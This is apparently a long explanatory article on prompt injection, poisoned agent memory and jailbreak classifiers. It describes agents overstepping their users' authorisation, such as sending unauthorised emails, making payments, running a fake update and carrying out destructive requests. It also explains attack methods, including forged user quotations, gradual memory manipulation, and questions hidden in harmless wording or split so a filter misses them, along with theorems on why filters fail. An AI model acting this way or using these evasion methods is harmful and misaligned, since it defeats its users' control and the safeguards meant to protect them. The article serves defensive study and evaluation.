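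In a test that Check Point Research describes, researchers used a single calendar invitation, rather than a web page, to get Comet to reveal a user's saved passwords. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports an attack that needs no planted text. The Claude extension for Chrome waits for the user to click before it starts certain built-in tasks, such as reading Gmail, but Manifold Security found that it didn't check whether the click was real. Any other extension in the same browser could fake one. The Claude extension would then treat the fake click as the user's instruction, and the model had no way to detect this.

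### Poisoned memory

Many assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. An attacker can therefore plant text that takes effect days or weeks later. In July 2026, Torres, Shrestha and Misra studied such an attack, which they call GhostWriter, in *When Agents Remember Too Much*.

In the main example, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent processes the email as it arrives and saves the new address to its memory. When the user later asks the agent to email the colleague, it looks up the saved address and sends the message to the attacker. The user's request is harmless, and by then the attacker's email may no longer be in the context window.

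Torres and colleagues tested 16 such scenarios, using emails and calendar invitations, on five designs of agent memory. They ran each design with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Before each test, the agent's memory held records of a simulated working week. The agents saved the attacker's content in about 98% of cases, and it later changed their behaviour at an average rate of about 60%.

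Vulnerability depended on both the memory's design and the kind of attack. Two of the five designs, Mem0 and ExpeL, rewrite material before saving it, which sometimes removed the attack. ExpeL was also the least vulnerable overall, with attack success rates as low as 28%, apparently because it stores records of past tasks as examples to learn from rather than as facts. But ExpeL followed a standard prompt injection containing an explicit command 92% of the time, while most of the other designs almost always ignored it.

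The researchers wrote each attack in two styles, either as an order, such as to copy a certain address on all client emails, or as a false statement or polite request. They then tested two existing defences against prompt injection on both styles. DataFilter, a model trained for the purpose, caught no attacks in either style. The other defence prompts a general-purpose model to look for injections. With ChatGPT as that model, it caught 85% of the attacks written as orders but only 6% of those written as statements or requests.

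ChatGPT seems to have been reacting to the commanding tone. Without it, little in the emails stood out, because honest colleagues also send emails announcing a new address. The two percentages come from a small set of scenarios that the researchers wrote themselves, so they may not hold for other emails, but the choice of examples alone can't explain such a large gap.

Torres and colleagues also built a defence, AM-Sentry, that checks a memory's source, potential harm and phrasing, both before saving it and before using it. The strictest version reduced the attack success rate to below 12% on average for three of the models and to 20% for Llama, with little loss of usefulness. The attacks weren't tailored to the defence, so these figures may be optimistic.

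An attacker can also manipulate an agent gradually through its memory. Check Point Research describes a test in which someone with no special privileges sent ordinary-looking messages over Discord, a chat service, to an agent called OpenClaw. The agent saved notes from these messages until it gave the sender's requests priority over its own rules. It then ran a fake system update that gave the sender control of the computer. The agent had refused the same command before the messages began, so checking only the final command would have missed most of the attack.

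### Attacks in real use

EchoLeak, BioShocking and GhostWriter were all demonstrations by researchers. Demonstrations can prove that an attack is possible and show the path it takes, but not how often criminals use it. Counts of known incidents don't show this either, because victims can't report attacks they don't notice. The EchoLeak email hid its role in the answer, and ShadowLeak could have left no trace on the victim's side. Several groups have therefore searched for planted text instead of victims.

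In the largest search for which they give full counts, Khodayari and colleagues scanned 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They confirmed about 12,100 injections on 9,700 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,400. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

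Only a minority of these injections were attempts at theft. Many others told AI systems to output random numbers or other nonsense. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify bots, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had planted 81% of the injections on their own pages. Fewer than 2% came from visitors' comments and posts, though a hostile comment on an otherwise honest site is still a real danger.

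Google also searched Common Crawl and published its results in April 2026. It found pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, and efforts to keep AI agents away, including a link to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and others to delete files on a user's machine. Google thought most of these were crude experiments and unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though apparently from a low base.

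Both searches had trouble telling attacks from discussions of attacks. When Khodayari and colleagues checked their matches in Common Crawl, 57% were not injections, and many of those were tutorials, documentation or news articles about them. The searches could also miss many attacks, because neither covered email or private documents, and Google noted that Common Crawl leaves out most social media. Both started from known phrases, so they would probably have missed a GhostWriter-style message that merely states a false fact. Their counts are best read as minimums for one type of attack on one part of the internet.

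Security companies have found clearer signs of criminal intent on individual sites. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes a page that advertised military-style glasses at a fake discount. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported injection of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a real ad-checking system. It also found sites that tried to make agents delete databases or buy subscriptions. The article opens with a note asking AI agents not to follow the commands it describes, though an agent that obeys the note is also taking instructions from a web page.

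Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes two more live operations. One was a fake documentation site for a Python software library. Hidden text presented a $3 licence as the solution to a programming error, and the site offered the same bogus licence to human visitors. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit, and tested it with 26 models in an isolated environment. Two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini made the payment, and the other 22 models did not.

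The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reported that none of the payments matched the small sum the site requested. Zscaler had therefore found a real scam site and some models it could fool, but no evidence that it had fooled anyone's agent. Amit Banker, a research director at Zscaler, suspected that the scammers kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

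The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text claiming that it was the official site. When Zscaler also supplied the real site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. Access to one reliable source seems to have helped the models more than studying the suspicious page closely.

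Legitimate businesses use these methods too. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. It found no hackers or scammers among the 31. Typically, a company's website had a button offering to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for the summary and also asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Like text that a user pastes into the chat, the request arrives under the user's role although someone else wrote it. Microsoft warned that the results varied between assistants and over time, and it didn't establish how many memories had changed.

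Check Point Research has data from customers' traffic rather than public pages. Its detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of what it observed. Injections often arrive inside long documents, so the company considers the rise consistent with more real attacks. But agents were also reading more long documents, and false positives alone could produce a rate of 1%. The figures would be more convincing if a person had checked a sample of the alarms. Check Point, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against these attacks, so they have a reason to stress the danger. Zscaler and Unit 42 named the sites they found, however, so others can check those findings.

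Criminals are probably becoming more interested in indirect prompt injection. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that they were developing tools to target AI agents. So far, though, the better-documented successful attacks have used other methods. Torres and colleagues cite a June 2026 news report that hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support chatbot into granting access. The attackers appear to have dealt with the chatbot directly as users, rather than through text it read from strangers. Check Point Research describes a campaign called Megalodon that hit more than 5,500 code repositories in one afternoon and installed itself in Claude Code and other AI coding tools. It was a copy of an earlier computer worm and spread as ordinary malicious software does.

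## Arguments that detection cannot be complete

### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers can prevent SQL injection without recognising which inputs are attacks. When a shop's website looks up orders by customer name, a parameterised query leaves a blank for the name, and the database works out what the query does before it receives the name. A visitor who types an SQL command as the name gets no results, because no customer has that name.

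Language models have no reliable way to keep data separate from instructions. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction. The model processes the recruiter's words and the candidate's in the same way. Developers can scan for attacks, mark which text is data, or train models to give instructions priority over data, but he thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be completely fixed in the way SQL injection can be. He advises buyers to beware of products that claim to stop it, and he is wary of filters that block known phrases because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

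*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. Its evidence is that attackers kept beating such defences when researchers tried them on image classifiers, and have so far done the same with language models. This is a good reason not to rely on the next defence of this type, but it can't rule out a new kind of model that separates instructions from data.

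Even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a problem that databases don't have. A programmer knows in advance what a database query should do, but an employee who asks an assistant to deal with a supplier's email is letting the email influence what the assistant does next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that agents often should follow instructions they find along the way, so a system also needs a rule for when this is safe. Some attacks also contain no instruction to separate, such as the GhostWriter emails that only announced a colleague's new address.

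### Contextual integrity

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) bases an impossibility argument on this problem. In one example, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of the department has approved it. The assistant needs to know whether the head really did. If it ignores everything in the email, it will also turn down people who really have approval.

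Their analysis uses contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether information should pass between two parties depends on the norms of the setting as well as on the information itself. For example, a patient's test results can properly go to her doctor but not to her employer. The theory describes each flow of information by five parameters, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend these to any action an agent takes. The last column below applies these parameters to the assistant that a stranger wants to trick into sending out sales figures.

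| Parameter | What the agent has to work out | What the stranger could fake |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request | An earlier message from the employee |
| Receiver | Who will get the result | An outside address presented as the finance director's |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | A claim that the figures are the stranger's own |
| Information type | What data or action the request involves | A description of the file as already public |
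| Transmission principle | What authority permits the action | A company policy or a manager's approval |

For any of these, an attacker can make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true. A defender who rejects all such claims will block the true ones, and a defender who accepts them will let attacks through.

The agent can also identify all five parameters correctly and still misjudge whether the action is legitimate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email asking the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting for days and may leave. Confirming the meeting serves the user if this is true, but if the sender invented the client's impatience, the same email is an attack that works by appealing to the user's interests.

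The formal version of the argument considers two situations that look identical to the agent. In one, the refund has been approved and the agent should pay. In the other, an attacker has sent the same email and the agent should not pay. Because the agent has the same information in both situations, it must pay with the same probability, *p*. It therefore pays the attacker with probability *p* and refuses the approved refund with probability 1 − *p*. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. An agent that always makes the same choice will certainly be wrong in one of the situations.

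The proof is sound, but it applies only if the two situations look identical. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say the theorem doesn't establish that such a pair exists in every deployment. If the assistant can look up the refund in a record of approvals that outsiders can't edit, or ask the head of the department, the situations no longer look the same and the theorem doesn't apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect that each method of verification will cover only some of the claims an attacker can invent, and that unverifiable claims will become more common as agents gain autonomy. This increase seems likely for claims about a client's mood, but less likely for claims about approvals, payments and addresses, which companies already record.

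The average error rate can also be much lower than the 50% figure. If one in 500 of these refund emails is false, an assistant that pays them all is wrong 0.2% of the time. That may be acceptable for small refunds, and the company could require a check for large ones. But the share of false emails could rise, because attackers who learn that a claim works will make it more often.

The paper is about prompt injection, but its theorem would apply equally to jailbreaks. However, asking the user is pointless when the request is for dual-use attack code, because a thief will lie. OpenAI and Anthropic run vetted-access programmes that try to supply the missing evidence from outside the conversation.

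### Experiments with false contexts

To test current defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model generate 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the emails in each pair differing in a single clause. One email claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, for example under a company policy, while the other might say only that an automated reply would be fine. None of the emails contained phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions.

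Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard, a classifier that looks for attacks in text, could barely distinguish the two types of email. The first had an AUROC of 0.43 and the second 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. The researchers had deliberately left out the vocabulary that such classifiers learn to detect, which weakens the result. A classifier trained on false claims of authority would probably do better, because those claims appear in the text. But it would also flag honest emails that mention a real approval, because nothing in the email shows whether the claim is true.

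The researchers then gave the emails to an assistant that could send replies. In one condition, the user asked only for a summary, so the assistant should never have replied. In the other, the user allowed replies, so it should nearly always have replied. They compared Llama 3.3 70B with SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained further to resist prompt injection.

| How often the assistant sent a reply | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign-70B |
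|---|---|---|
| Summary only, neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Summary only, email claiming authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies allowed, neutral email | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies allowed, email claiming authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign's training made unauthorised replies much more common. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught the model to resist only the familiar wording of injections, or that it assumed a simpler setting in which the assistant should never act on outside text. The false claims raised the rate of unauthorised replies by only three or four percentage points in either model. The assistants' main failure was replying when the user had asked only for a summary, and they did this about as often when nobody was trying to deceive them.

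In another test, both models had instructions to summarise emails and report anything suspicious. The emails contained about 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest. Neither model obeyed any of the injections, but Llama reported 89.8% of them and SecAlign only 54.6%. Training a model to disregard planted text may therefore also stop it from warning people about that text. The test compared only one pair of models, so other training methods may not have the same side effect.

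The most successful attacks were adaptive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to an assistant that ran on the same model and whose user had not authorised any replies. For each of 150 scenarios, the attacker made three independent series of up to 15 attempts, with feedback from another model after each attempt. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Most often, the attacker forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the email. The assistant then treated the forged message as the user's instruction, although in one published example it had identified the original email as a prompt injection.

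The attacker had up to 45 attempts per scenario and the original emails had one, which accounts for some of the difference but not most of it, because the attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The attacker also knew the assistant's system prompt and had advice from the researchers to forge quotations, which a real attacker might have to discover. The best emails, unchanged, also worked against Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and GPT-5.4 in 63.3%.

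These attacks are strong evidence against trusting a model to judge emails by reading them, but much weaker evidence that nobody can detect the deception. A mail program can look in the employee's sent folder to check whether he sent the quoted message, but the assistant in the experiment had no such tool.

Attacks that relied on persuasion alone would be harder to check. The researchers told the attacker to argue, for example, that doing nothing would cause harm, and not to invent quotations or agreements. These attacks rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They worked on GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of cases, but the attacker sometimes broke the rules and claimed that the user had agreed, so the researchers treat this figure as approximate.

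Two further experiments used no deceptive text. In the first, the user gave an agent permission to handle one kind of request from a colleague, who later asked for something else. Some of the 300 scenarios involved destructive actions or leaks. When the agents had no record of the colleague's earlier, legitimate requests, they carried out between 29.9% and 36.2% of the improper ones, depending on the model. With that record, the rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5% for GPT-5.4, and the agents still carried out at least 93% of proper requests.

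In the second, a colleague's email combined a task the user had authorised, such as updating a tracker, with a message to an outsider that the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed his approval, GPT-5.2 still sent the message in 12% of scenarios, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Clear instructions and relevant history prevented many of the errors. An attacker could also exploit the history by making harmless requests first, so that the agent later accepts a harmful one.

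### Programs that rewrite the prompt

Some defences rewrite a prompt before the model reads it, removing dangerous content and leaving the rest alone. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a limit on such programs, which they call wrappers, and verified the proof with the proof checker Lean. They show that a wrapper can't have all of the following properties at once:

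- It is continuous, meaning that a small enough change to the prompt makes only a small change to the rewritten version.
- It preserves utility, meaning that it leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that every rewritten prompt is safe.

A simplified case shows why. Let each prompt be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how harmful the model's answer would be, and call a prompt safe if its number is below 0.5. The wrapper has to leave safe prompts such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.4999 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must leave 0.5 unchanged too, so it lets through a prompt that isn't safe. The general proof applies the same reasoning to any space of prompts that contains both safe and unsafe ones and is connected, meaning that it doesn't split into separate pieces.

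The prompt that gets through is exactly on the threshold. If the operator sets the threshold low enough, the model's answer to it is harmless, and the theorem has no practical consequence. Bhatt and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result for cases where harmfulness rises steeply just past the threshold. Let *G* be the rate of that rise, *K* the largest factor by which the wrapper can increase the distance between two prompts, and *ℓ* the most that harmfulness changes per unit of distance when the wrapper moves a prompt. If *G* is greater than *ℓ*(*K* + 1), the wrapper can't reduce the harmfulness fast enough, and a whole region of prompts remains unsafe.

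They tested this on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, arranged by how indirectly a prompt asked for unsafe content and how strongly it appealed to authority. Of the map's 82 filled cells, 66 were unsafe. For one wrapper, *G* was 23.6 and *ℓ*(*K* + 1) was 1.77, so the condition held easily. The theorem predicted that three particular cells would remain unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. But this wrapper moved prompts almost sideways on the map, a direction in which harmfulness hardly changes, so it was unlikely to help much. They also tried wrappers that jump abruptly from one cell to another, and those with a long enough reach left no unsafe cells.

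The theorem is therefore correct but easy to avoid. An ordinary detector is discontinuous, because it passes a prompt that scores just below its threshold and blocks one that scores just above. Bhatt and colleagues say their result doesn't cover blocklists, classifiers that reject inputs, output filters, human review or safety training.

Continuity is also an odd requirement for text, since there is no smooth path from one word to the next. The researchers therefore treat real prompts as points on a continuous surface, and also prove a version of the result for finite sets of prompts. In that version, a wrapper that preserves utility and makes every prompt safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. The researchers acknowledge that this is how such a defence works, not a failure. But it means that anyone who wants to record attacks has to do so before the wrapper runs.

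The paper has prompt injection in its title, but its tests used requests for unsafe content, which are jailbreaks. The mathematics applies to both kinds of attack if every prompt can be scored for harmfulness. Scoring is harder for injections, because the harm in an action such as forwarding a file depends on what the user wanted, which may not be clear from the prompt.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

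A filter usually has to use much less computing time than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can exist for which no such filter can recognise harmful prompts. Its main theorem covers filters whose running time is limited to well below the model's own.

The construction hides a harmful request in the wording of a harmless one. A request for dinner ideas can be worded in many ways, and a simple language model that generates such requests chooses between words at random. The attacker encrypts the harmful request into digits that look random and uses them to make these choices instead. The result reads like any other question about dinner. The target model recovers the digits from the wording, decrypts the harmful request and obeys it.

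To decrypt the request, the model has to solve a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In the original version, from 1996, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. With *n* = 77 and a starting number of 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The attacker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so he can take a shortcut. He multiplies 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, divides 2¹⁰ by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, *n* is too large to factor, and there are so many squarings that the model has time to do them but the filter doesn't. Adding more processors doesn't help the filter, because each squaring needs the previous result.

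The main weakness of this argument is that it proves only that such a model can exist. Someone would have to build or train a model to extract digits from somebody's choice of words and perform a long series of squarings on them. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but reply that flaws of this sort have mattered before. They cite a weakness in Ethereum contracts that had seemed artificial until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't make this attack likely. A more realistic concern is that a filter that uses little compute may fail to interpret something the model can, such as a request in a rare language.

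An operator could also avoid the theorem's limit by running a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with a trusted filter that capable could use it in place of the untrusted model. A company might still want both, because a model that is good at judging requests may be bad at writing software, but the company would pay for roughly twice the computing. The theorem also assumes that the filter can't examine the model's weights or internal workings, so the result doesn't apply to detectors that can.

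The paper includes several related results:

- If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public key, even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail. This describes a model with a deliberate back door.
- Filters on the model's output can fail too, if the harm becomes apparent only when something in the outside world decodes the answer. Ball and colleagues give the less exotic example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.
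- A filter that rewrites prompts can fail if the hidden message survives the rewriting, in the same way that some watermarks in AI-generated text are designed to survive editing.

All these results are about harmful content, so they mainly concern jailbreaks. But the hidden-message construction doesn't depend on who wrote the prompt, so a stranger could in principle put such a message in a web page. An injection usually has to end in a visible action, such as sending a file, and a program can check whether the user permitted that action without decoding the page.

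### Recent results in complexity theory and cryptography

These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and AI systems made several discoveries about hard problems in 2026. The best known is the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that the hypothesis concerned the worst-case time needed to solve satisfiability problems, which ask whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Researchers had believed that this time grows exponentially with problem size.

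The refutation doesn't undermine Ball and colleagues. Their results with secret and public keys require only that no algorithm can break the encryption in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be much slower than polynomial. For example, factoring methods faster than exponential have existed for decades, and cryptographers compensate by using larger numbers.

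Anyone who could factor *n* quickly could take the attacker's shortcut through the time-lock puzzle, and a large quantum computer could do this. Cryptographers have therefore built newer puzzles from a lattice problem called learning with errors, which requires recovering secret numbers from equations containing small random errors. In November, *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) applied the method behind the refutation to some versions of this problem. The derivation, which ChatGPT wrote with a lot of prompting from Smart, gives an attack whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially under certain conditions, but it would be faster than existing methods only on astronomically large problems.

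Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography at the end of November. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers found no new way for conventional computers to break it. One paper describes a quantum attack on two encryption standards that would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so it is purely theoretical. Earlier in the year, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher, but the proofs don't depend on either.

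The remaining uncertainty is whether the 1996 puzzle still works. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected schemes, and nobody has described the weaknesses in detail, but they said the US government's new post-quantum standards were unaffected. If the weaknesses make it easy to factor large numbers, the puzzle no longer works, and the main theorem would need a different one, perhaps built from lattices.

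One of Ball and colleagues' constructions would still work even if all of these assumptions failed. If the attacker and the model share a secret string of random digits as long as the message, combining the message with the string can produce a perfectly random result. No filter without the secret can detect the message, however much computing power it has. Each secret works for only one message, and the construction again requires a model that cooperates with the attacker.

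### Worst cases and repeated attempts

A proof that every detector misses at least one attack applies equally to a detector that misses one in a million and one that misses half. The theorems above don't establish how many real attacks a good detector would miss, which can be measured only by testing.

The worst case still matters, because attackers look for it. If a detector misses 1% of attacks at random, an attacker who sends 200 different emails has about an 87% chance of getting at least one past it. Attackers who learn from their failures, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the experiment with forged messages, need fewer attempts. Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice them. David C expects attackers will usually have to refine their attacks, and recommends logging failed tool calls because they may reveal an attack early.

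Checks outside the text also have drawbacks. Looking something up in a company's records is quick, but someone has to connect the assistant to those records and keep outsiders from editing them. Asking the user works for more kinds of claim, but it interrupts him, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that people may approve permission requests they don't understand. An assistant that asked about every email would save its user little time, so it makes sense to ask only before actions that are expensive or hard to undo.

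## Tests of classifiers against jailbreaks

Some of the largest published tests of detectors concern jailbreaks, where a detector has a fairly clear target. A developer can write down in advance a rule that its model must not explain how to make a nerve agent, whoever asks, and check every answer against it. The check doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's trick, because a role-play and a false claim to be a chemist are useful to the attacker only if they produce the same instructions.

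Nobody can write such a list for prompt injection, because an act such as forwarding a file is wrong only if this particular user didn't want it.

### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds filters from a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the model may and may not produce. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not (Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Without the list of permitted content, the filter tends to block too many harmless questions.

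A language model that wasn't trained to refuse requests then writes questions and answers in every category. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model generates new attacks. The researchers add harmless questions and use the whole collection to train two classifiers, which are also language models. They can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples.

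The input classifier reads the prompt. It blocks forbidden questions and requests to reply in code, which might get an answer past the output classifier. The output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the surrounding program stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an answer that opens with the history of a chemical might score 0.03, rise to 0.2 when it turns to ingredients, and pass 0.5 at the first production step, so the user would get the history but not the procedure.

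The timing of a classifier's alarm matters because the program can't take back text the user has already read. During the first large test, a software fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had raised an alarm. One tester appeared to have beaten the classifiers until Anthropic found the fault.

### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on nearly every question in a dangerous field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with each. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, he would get all ten only about 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak would let him use the same method at every step.

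Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that could get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people, and about 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. A language model graded the answers they obtained against checklists drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it earned at least half the points that the model without safeguards would.

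None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. When the researchers required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five. The best reports mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that collected points. But this prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have used it in a product.

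The researchers then built a more practical version with a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. In an automated test on chemical weapons, it reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 real conversations, a difference that could be due to chance, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system of this kind. Anthropic reported that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. The system held for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

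The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could update them in a real product. But a real attacker can take longer than a week.

### Disguised questions and answers

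Checking a model's answer can work regardless of the trick that produced it, but only if the checker can understand the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could evade both of the earlier classifiers. Some attackers split a question into pieces and scattered them through harmless material, so that the input classifier missed the question but the model could reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer in terms that made sense only with the question, which the output classifier had not read.

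Disguising an attack can make the model less competent, which makes its answers less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly, but two attacks of this kind lowered its score to 49% and 32.3%. The added mistakes would hurt a novice who can't spot them, but the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

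The researchers' remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. It made attacks harder but increased the computation needed for screening by 50%. They reduced that computation by putting a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier can raise many false alarms without users noticing, because an alarm only sends the exchange to the larger classifier.

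In the final version, the first filter is a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing each token. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't get an exchange flagged. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combined the two scores with nearly equal weight. The combination caught more attacks than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

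The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Screening cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious breaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
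| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs much less to run. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The company compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, a fall of 87%. But in the newer comparison, the system with separate classifiers had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

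The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thin, because serious breaks are rare. If the final system were as easy to break as the one with separate classifiers, we would expect about 3.7 serious breaks in 198,000 attempts, but there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Paid testers also failed to find one for the version with two external classifiers, but experts outside the bounty programme succeeded with considerable effort and automated tools. When bounty testers find no universal jailbreak, that is therefore only weak evidence that better-equipped attackers would fail too.

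### Classifiers in current products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier triggers, a less capable model usually answers instead. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That is far more than the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, although a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers covered more subjects.

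Much of the difference was deliberate. Anthropic set the thresholds so that the classifiers would also block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. In biology, the classifiers blocked almost everything at first. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the rules and retrained the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model afterward. Users could ask about lab results and symptoms with much less trouble.

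Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other testers spent thousands of hours on its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic. Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a narrower way past the safeguards, getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone and did not restore Fable 5 until 1 July.

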